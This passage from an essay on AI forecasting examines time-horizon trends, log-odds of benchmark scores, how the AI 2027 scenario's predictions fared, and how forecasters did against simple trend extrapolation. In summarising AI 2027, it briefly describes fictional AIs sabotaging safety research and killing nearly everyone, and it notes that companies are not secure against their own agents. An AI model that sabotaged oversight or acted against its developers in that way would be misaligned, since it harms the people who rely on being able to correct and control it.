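The forecast from the shortest window, six months, has already proved wrong. If the 50% horizon had doubled every 45.5 days, it would have grown from about 12 hours in February to nearly 770 hours, or about 19 working weeks, by November 20, when METR published its update. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about one working week. Six months of data contain only a few new models, so one unusually good result can largely determine the slope.

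Forecasts fitted to the longest window of data have also done badly. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, growth has been about tenfold a year since 2024 (a doubling time of 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before (7.6 months). METR's new series also has a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and Newsroom America reports that growth on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential, so the faster trend has held through 2026.

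Two individual readings would be a poor way to check this. Going from Opus 4.6's published horizon of 12 hours to a 40-hour working week in nine months takes 1.7 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. Starting from the seven hours that METR gets without its public tasks, it takes 2.5 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. A trend fitted to many models depends much less on which figure is right.

The forecasters who expected growth to slow pointed to reinforcement learning, which companies had rapidly increased from 2024. Companies could multiply that part of training while it was small, but not once it took up most of the computing budget. *METR Time Horizons* expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had also leaned towards this explanation of the faster growth, partly because other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including ones on which nobody expected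 superexponential growth. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

That slowdown had not come by November 2026, though the period these forecasters named isn't over. The AI Futures Project had already revised its view in its update for the first quarter of 2026. Lifland joined Kokotajlo in shortening his doubling time, to 4.5 months, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. For Kokotajlo, the rate makes nearly as much difference as the curve. Switching to a pure exponential had delayed his date for fully automated coding by five years, and a doubling time of about four months then moved it four years earlier.

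Lifland also fits the horizon to the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar time, because he expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow if AI has not automated much work within a few years. Suppose that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, algorithmic progress adds another factor of 3.0, and the horizon doubles every four months. If training compute stopped growing while algorithms improved at the same rate, the doubling time would rise to nearly nine months. The trend would then seem to break when plotted against calendar time, though it would still be a straight line when plotted against effective compute.

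### A first test of the superexponential curve

Twenty months of data are now available to test the curve in AI 2027, in which the doubling time falls by the same amount every month. Starting from 4.5 months in March 2025, it should have reached 2.5 months by November 2026, and the 80% horizon should have been about 12 hours. A plain exponential, with the doubling time fixed at 4.5 months, gives a horizon of about five and a half hours for the same date.

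GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon, inferred from its working-week result to be roughly four to eight hours, is closer to the exponential curve's prediction. The measured doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two curves' predictions. Both figures fit a curve on which each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, half the reduction the authors assumed. That curve gives a doubling time of 3.5 months and a horizon of seven and a half hours, and its horizon becomes infinite in September 2032.

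The evidence therefore counts against 10% without ruling out superexponential growth. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says progress in 50% horizons is already well into a superexponential phase. The milder curve and the exponential give dates for reaching 20,000 hours that are nearly two years apart, but over the past 20 months they differed by less than the measurement uncertainty.

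### Scores in percentages

Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions an AI gets right, which can't exceed 100, but a rising straight line or exponential eventually passes that limit. Lifland and Jurkovic note that benchmark scores often follow logistic curves. Forecasters usually extend a logistic curve by converting each score into odds, the number of successes per failure, and taking the logarithm, which turns a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% into a straight line.

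Suppose an AI scores 2% on a new test and its successor scores 10% a year later. The odds of a correct answer have gone from 1 to 49 to 1 to 9, a 5.4-fold increase. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the scores over the next three years will be about 38%, 77% and 95%.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | | −3.9 | |
| 1 | 10% | 8 | −2.2 | 1.7 |
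| 2 | 38% | 28 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 77% | 39 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 95% | 18 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Measured in percentage points, progress seems to speed up in the second year and slow down in the fourth, although the underlying rate never changes. The score takes about 2.6 years to rise from 10% to 90%. A forecaster would expect this rise to take ten years if they extended the first year's gain of eight points, or 1.4 years if they assumed that the score would keep growing fivefold a year, which would also lead them to expect an impossible score of 250% soon afterwards.

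Progress looks steadier in log-odds because test questions vary in difficulty. An AI that scores 2% can answer only the easiest questions, and a small improvement lets it answer only a few more. Near 50%, many questions are close to the limit of its ability, so the same improvement adds many points. Near the top, only a few hard questions remain, so the gains shrink again.

Log-odds also connect percentage scores with time horizons. METR's formula for the chance of success gives odds of (h/t)^β on a task of length t, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. If the horizon grows exponentially and the slope stays fixed, the log-odds on tasks of any length rise in a straight line. With Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by 1.5. Going from a 2% to a 90% success rate multiplies the odds by 441, which takes about 15 doublings, or four and a half years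 at the current rate.

Converting scores to log-odds exaggerates errors at the low end of the scale. On a test with 500 questions, 2% is ten correct answers. If five were lucky guesses, the true starting score was 1%, the yearly gain in log-odds is 2.4 instead of 1.7, and the forecast reaches 90% nine months sooner. Starting the fit once scores are above about 10% avoids most of this problem, but it leaves less time before the test saturates.

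The assumed ceiling can also be wrong. If faulty questions limit honest scores to 84%, as they may on SWE-bench Verified, the AI in the example never reaches 90%. It reaches 80% about ten months later than forecast, even though its ability grows at a constant rate.

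## What did the AI 2027 scenario get right and wrong?

*AI 2027* also predicts revenue, computing power and Chinese policy for specific dates, many of which have passed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for accuracy and tried to give concrete figures, although they knew that so much detail meant describing only one of many possible futures.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In Lifland's summary on AXRP, AIs mostly get better at coding until the end of 2026 and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they come close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model. The AIs then improve their own successors and reach superintelligence within about a year. When staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on and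 the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down long enough to build AIs that do what people want.

Kokotajlo chose 2027 before the team built its forecasting model. When drafting began in 2024, it was his median date for AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. His median was later by the time of publication, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland says the timelines model therefore served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Titotal's criticisms of the model weaken that reasoning, but they don't show that the story's predictions for 2025 and 2026 were wrong.

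Those two years are also the uneventful part of the scenario. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 contains two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that the first could come true without the second.

### How the authors scored 2025

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It gave each prediction a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are moving at the scenario's pace and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The leading company in the scenario reaches $500 billion less than three months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months. The project gave valuation a multiplier of 0.44.

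The project then averaged the scores by category, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method, and summarised the result as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. These figures are higher mostly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If those seven were on schedule on average, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to give 75% overall.

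The project preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't count for nearly half the score. It is mainly uncertain about what AIs can do with a given amount of compute, and the other categories give more direct evidence on that. This seems reasonable, but it means the 65% depends on a judgement about which predictions matter, as well as on how fast AI progressed.

The table sorts the main results by the part of the forecast that was wrong.

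| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Measured series and curve |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | Model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace | None |
| The same, against the published graph | Path drawn in error | 0.66 times the predicted pace | Mistake in the graph |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | Growth slightly too slow |
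| The same, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Growth much too slow |
| AI's speed-up of AI research, end of 2025 | Steady rise | 17% of the predicted pace | Starting value too high |
| Computing power, end of 2025 | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace | None, except perhaps the largest training run |
| China centralises its AI companies, mid-2026 | Yes | No | Real-world assumption |

### Test scores and time horizons

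AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5%, a gain of about a fifth of the predicted rise. Forecasters in the 2025 survey made a similar error. They expected 88% by the end of the year, and the best score was 81%. Both forecasts exceeded the limit of about 84% set by the benchmark's faulty tests.

The time-horizon result depends on which line the measurements are compared with. The project's figure of 1.04 comes from comparing them with a central path among the model runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The figure of 0.66 comes from comparing them with the graph in which titotal found errors, which the team had shared as an illustration. Anyone who used that graph would have concluded that AI had fallen a third behind, when it was on the model's actual path.

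The close match at the end of 2025 has not lasted. The model's central path reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026, but GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably between four and eight hours. In October, Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. Going from 15 minutes to 120 hours takes 8.9 doublings, and there have been four or five.

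The gap in hours exaggerates the delay. On a superexponential path, the last doublings take the least time, so an AI that is a few months late can have a time horizon many times shorter than predicted. This also means that the path had hardly diverged from a plain exponential one by the end of 2025, so the 1.04 was weak evidence for it.

### Revenue

The scenario's revenue forecast was slightly too low for 2025 and far too low for 2026. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic reportedly reached that level by the end of July, already above the scenario's $55 billion for the end of the year. Anthropic's revenue had grown sevenfold in seven months, from $9 billion, while the scenario's leading company only doubles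 its revenue in the nine months to September.

These are run rates, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and companies can misstate them. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), OpenAI had first indicated $70 billion for September, so the corrected figure is about $50 billion. The corrected figure is still almost a third above the scenario's number, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

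Company valuations lagged behind the scenario at first but had caught up by spring 2026. Lifland wrote in the comments on Second Thoughts that they were then close to the $1 trillion the scenario gives for April 2026.

### Uplift

In the scenario, AI software progresses 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 as it would with human researchers alone, and 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year. This speedup drives the leap in 2027, so the low score for uplift attracted the most criticism. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important component of the forecast and that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are further from real-world ability.

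Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. After they wrote the scenario, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and after reading it they lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

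A made-up example shows how this produces such a low score. Suppose a forecaster expects uplift to rise from 1.15 to 1.35 in a year. It later turns out that uplift rose from 1.00 to 1.18. The true rise was 0.18, or 90% of the predicted 0.20. But measured from the original starting value of 1.15, uplift rose by only 0.03, or 15% of the prediction.

The mistake also affects the headline score. If the 65% were a plain average of five equally weighted categories, scoring uplift as on schedule instead of 17% would raise it to 82%. The starting value was still wrong, which matters because the scenario's later events depend on the level of uplift as well as its growth, but that is a different error from expecting AI to improve six times too fast.

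Later evidence suggests that much of the gap has closed. METR's estimate implies that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.8, close to the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026, though the estimate is very uncertain.

### Agents, rival companies and China

The project also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 correct. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, but few people used them, while coding agents caught on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. But people gave it less of their work through Slack and Teams than the scenario had suggested. The authors thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than expected.

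These grades deserve less weight than the numbers because the authors graded their own work. They also acknowledged that some passages were easy to get right, since they described training methods that companies already used in April 2025. One commenter disputed their claim that AI's ability to help make bioweapons was on track. The project had cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to move their models into higher risk categories. The commenter replied that both companies had done so as a precaution, and that studies of novices reveal little about whether AI could help someone build a working weapon.

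The scenario overestimated both the leading company's advantage and how long companies keep new models private. Its leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the project put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. A reader also pointed out that companies were releasing their best models about a month after they had them internally, whereas in the scenario, as the reader understood it, OpenBrain uses a new model privately for four months or more. The project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this.

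The clearest political miss was the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government combines its companies' AI work and prioritizes acquiring chips. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it would probably have heard if this had happened. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The section's technical forecast was much more accurate. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the gap was about seven months on a combined index of benchmarks.

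In the scenario, OpenBrain's security is also strong enough by then to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI meet that standard, because they are not yet secure against their own AI agents.

### The August 2026 score

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the overall estimate to roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. Part of the increase may come from a change in what they graded. They dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst results, and the late-2025 computing figures, which were among the better ones. They also scored uplift separately for public and internal models. Comparing the February and August numbers therefore doesn't show how much AI progress sped up in between.

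AI 2027's largest error in August was its forecast of public attention to AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they thought people were paying much more attention than a year earlier. That error has little to do with how fast AI improves, so including it makes the pace score a worse guide to when AI milestones will arrive.

Kokotajlo uses the score to adjust his forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. He calculated that it would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after publication, so the wait is 20 months divided by the pace. At 90% the date is February 2027, and at 65% it is November 2027. The disagreement over how to average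 the scores therefore changes the date by only about nine months. However, the method assumes that AI progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, and that fraction could change if growth speeds up or slows down.

### Why the authors' dates moved

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the forecasters had pushed back their prediction of superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that several articles exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo's median had fallen from about 2070 to 2027.

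Lifland first pushed back his median in July 2025 because of corrections to the original model and METR's trial. He moved it again in November, after seeing early results from the replacement model that the AI Futures Project published in December. The new model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive five years later than the old model did with its superexponential curve. The project attributed part of that delay to each change it had made.

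| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Researchers need computing power for experiments | About 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than predicted with the old parameters. Nearly all of the rest came from correcting assumptions. In the old model, an AI that permanently doubled research effort also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The team had overlooked diminishing returns, which usually make each further improvement harder to find. The old model also assumed that research needed only people, but researchers also have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

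Lifland had partly allowed for such errors. In April 2025 his own median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he distrusted the model and expected unknown problems to cause delays. He still adds time for unknown problems, but less than before, because the team has tested the newer model more thoroughly.

The dates then moved earlier. The table gives each forecaster's median for the Automated Coder.

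| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Shorter doubling time |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added, other small changes |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier mainly because new data led them to shorten their doubling times. Kokotajlo cut his from 5.5 months to 4. Getting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to three working years takes 12.3 doublings, so by the date formula this cut brings his date forward by about 18 months, three times as much as his lower threshold does. Lifland reported no change of threshold, and his date moved by a similar amount to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's date moved less in the full model than the formula gives, because the model's doublings get faster anyway.

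For the August dates, the AI Futures Project also decided to assume that progress would be as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to allow for government action or other deliberate delays. The new assumption makes the forecast easier to interpret, but a delay caused by regulation would no longer count as an error.

### Why they added uplift and revenue

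The forecasters were still unsure which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and how sharply the curve should bend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing only the parameter for the bend, which sets whether each doubling gets easier or harder, could move the project's date from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland and his colleagues prefer to extend coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that they expect to grow exponentially is uplift minus 1. If U0 is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and T the doubling time, then

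t = T × log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Reaching the threshold would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Threshold 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
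| Uplift today 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |

The choice of threshold matters much less here than it did for time horizons. Using 32, the median in the project's full model, delays the date by only four months, while an exponential curve reaches the two published horizon thresholds for a superhuman coder 28 months apart.

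However, the method depends heavily on today's uplift, which is the number that AI 2027 got wrong. Kokotajlo used 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought those results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. At the high end, a survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Depending on the value used, the date falls anywhere from September 2027 to April 2030.

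The growth rate is also uncertain. In the Anthropic surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model. Some of the growth may also come from the change of method, since the first figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

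For revenue, the project used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the index now gains about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect slower growth, fivefold to sevenfold a year, because companies can't keep increasing the share of their chips that serves customers. At sixfold growth, an error as large as the one in OpenAI's first September figure would shift the date by only about two months. It is harder to estimate how much an AI company would earn when it automates coding, and the forecasters have to guess that too.

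All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo called a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the parameters and all three methods share a model of how computing power and research grow. The project acknowledged that its members might have been biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

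### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like* that described each year up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who didn't notice the date might mistake the post for a garbled but basically reasonable history. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he had a reason to judge the earlier post favorably, but Nardo reached a similar view by checking its claims individually.

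The post correctly predicted chatbots that write out notes to themselves before answering, followed by AI agents working in groups. Its estimate of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest training run of 2024 was roughly right. Kokotajlo also expected a surge of AI propaganda, but it was much weaker than he had feared. He expected the internet to divide into separate ideological worlds, which did not happen. He also expected AIs to change people's political views, and now thinks he was probably wrong about that.

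Nardo argues that forecasters can extend a technical trend on a graph but have no comparable data for how voters or governments will react. AI 2027's record fits this explanation, since its predictions about Chinese policy and public attention did worse than those about computing power. But Kokotajlo says he wrote the 2021 post almost entirely from intuition, so its success doesn't fit easily with the project's view that extending trends has the better record.

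*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, relied more openly on trend lines. He added up yearly gains of about threefold each in computing power and algorithms, and argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. About two years later, reviewers found that effective compute had grown roughly as he expected and that investment had exceeded his forecast. Revenue had fallen short of the $100 billion a year he sketched, though OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure by August 2026. The deadlines for an AI researcher and for a US government project to build one had not yet arrived.

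The clearest miss the reviewers found concerned open models, which anyone can download. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade as American companies kept their best methods secret, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading closed ones. He had a trend for the leading companies' computing power, but only an assumption about how quickly competitors could copy or match their methods. That assumption matters to his political argument, because secrecy preserves a lead only if others can't soon build something almost as good.

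## Do forecasters who follow the trend line beat those who adjust it?

The AI Futures Project's view that extending trends beats intuition matches a finding about political forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper suggests that AI experts could do better, because progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular enough for experts to use in their forecasts. Most AI forecasters do start from a trend, then adjust it because they expect a slowdown, distrust the data or find the result hard to believe. Since 2022, several groups have recorded forecasts that can now be compared with both the outcome and what the trend alone would have predicted.

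### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those questions.

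Four of the answers concerned AI's abilities. Language models did far better than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
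|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raise all four scores together, so the result is closer to one large underestimate than to four separate ones. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

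Forecasts of the inputs to AI were also low. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar compared them with estimates by Epoch AI, which put the yearly growth in training spending at 34 to 91%. The superforecasters expected 6 to 11%, and the experts 6 to 20%. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI's range was 1.6- to 4.5-fold a year, while the superforecasters' was 1.2- to 1.6-fold and the experts' 1.4- to 1.7-fold. Multiplying the top of each group's ranges gives combined growth of 1.8-fold a year for superforecasters and 2.0-fold for experts. Both are below the 2.2-fold growth from the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges. Even those ranges look low now, since Epoch AI later estimated that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

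Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their advantage on the AI questions may therefore come more from general optimism about technology than from a better understanding of AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

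Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This is the best-known evidence for following the trend line, but it is weaker than it looks because it covers all 38 questions, not just the ones about AI. Many of them asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and mechanical rules predict both well. But a forecast that AI test scores would stay the same would have been very inaccurate. Metaculus, a forecasting site, found that its combined forecasts on AI questions clearly outperformed naive baselines, though that is easier than beating a trend fitted to the same data.

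An earlier experiment suggests that experts can learn to adjust less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of benchmark scores that Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. At first, both experts and superforecasters guessed far too low. By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

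### The AI Digest survey

The 2025 survey whose revenue question appeared earlier had very different participants. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited the 421 forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column shows how often the outcome fell within the 80% ranges that some respondents gave.

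| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human expert = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
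| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38 to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The table shows two starting values in places because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. On FrontierMath, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% above. The close match in the table therefore comes from combining errors in opposite directions. The later forecasters also started from too high a score. OpenAI had reported about 25% for o3 from its own tests, but Epoch AI, whose tests determined the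 result, measured no more than 18.7%.

Among respondents who explained their RE-Bench forecasts, those who predicted a score between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. The outcome, 1.13, fell in that range. Those who predicted more than 1.2 had usually adjusted upwards, arguing that companies would train for such tasks or that reasoning models would suit them. Some went above 1.82, the highest score the tasks seem to allow. This comparison is only suggestive, because few people explained their forecasts and those who extended a trend did not all extend the same one. The outcome also comes from one model on five of the seven problems.

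On Cybench, a hacking test, adjusting the trend made forecasts less accurate. Many forecasters argued that the test was hard, without saying how that should change the predicted score, or that companies would hesitate to publish high scores. Anthropic published one anyway, with 32 of 39 tasks solved. The trend data was also incomplete. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the organisers did not know about an evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute while the question was open.

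SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubts that the benchmark's faulty tests capped the score, because it estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty and 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's audit implies a cap below 87%, but the two figures are compatible if models solved some of the faulty problems by remembering leaked fixes.

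Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Members of the AI Futures Project, who expect fast progress, did well overall. The best of those who shared their names placed 10th out of 413. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had overestimated progress.

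The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, but only 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had argued that AI would not soon invent new threats, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher weapons rating by meaningfully helping people with basic training to create known ones. These questions had no trend data to extend, so the forecasts depended entirely on judgement.

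### Revenue, where the trend itself was too slow

The survey's largest error was on the revenue question. In the earlier rerun, the assumed growth rate contributed more to that error than the outdated starting figure did. Epoch AI also checked whether respondents had confused annualized revenue with the year's total. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the right measure and two the wrong one.

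A forecaster who strictly followed the trend would also have guessed too low. You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024. Applying that rate to the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives about $20 billion, which is closer than the median forecast of $16 billion but still a third below the actual figure.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to reach about $17 billion. Applying her growth multiple to the corrected starting value gives about $24 billion, so the outdated value accounts for roughly half of her error, a larger share than for the median respondent.

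The first months of 2026 gave a cleaner test. Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to each company's revenue and found growth of 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and 10-fold at Anthropic, or 7-fold counting only the months since July 2025. It called this an aggressive way to forecast. It also cites reports that the companies expected slower growth, with OpenAI budgeting for 2.2-fold in 2026 and Anthropic for 4-fold at most. The table applies each rate for seven months.

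| | Start of 2026 | Company's own rate | Fitted trend | Reported by August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $21 billion | $33 billion | $43 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $20 billion | $28 to $35 billion | $65 billion |

Extending the trend gave about the right revenue for OpenAI but barely half the actual figure for Anthropic. The companies' own forecasts were more cautious and less accurate in both cases. Part of Anthropic's lead exists because it counts the full price that customers pay through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. That difference is too small to make a forecast of $20 billion accurate.

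### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the survey asked what it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

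Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, doubling every seven months, the old rate, gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is the experts' median. Doubling every 3.6 months, the rate since 2024, gives about 7.5 hours. The panellists may not have calculated it this way, but their median matches a trend that had already been too slow for two years.

Their longer forecast was slower than any trend. The median expert thought an AI was as likely as not to reach an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of at least 18 months, more than twice what METR had measured over 2019 to 2025. Some respondents may have doubted that METR could still measure such long horizons, but that doesn't easily explain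 the public's median of 2037.

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026.

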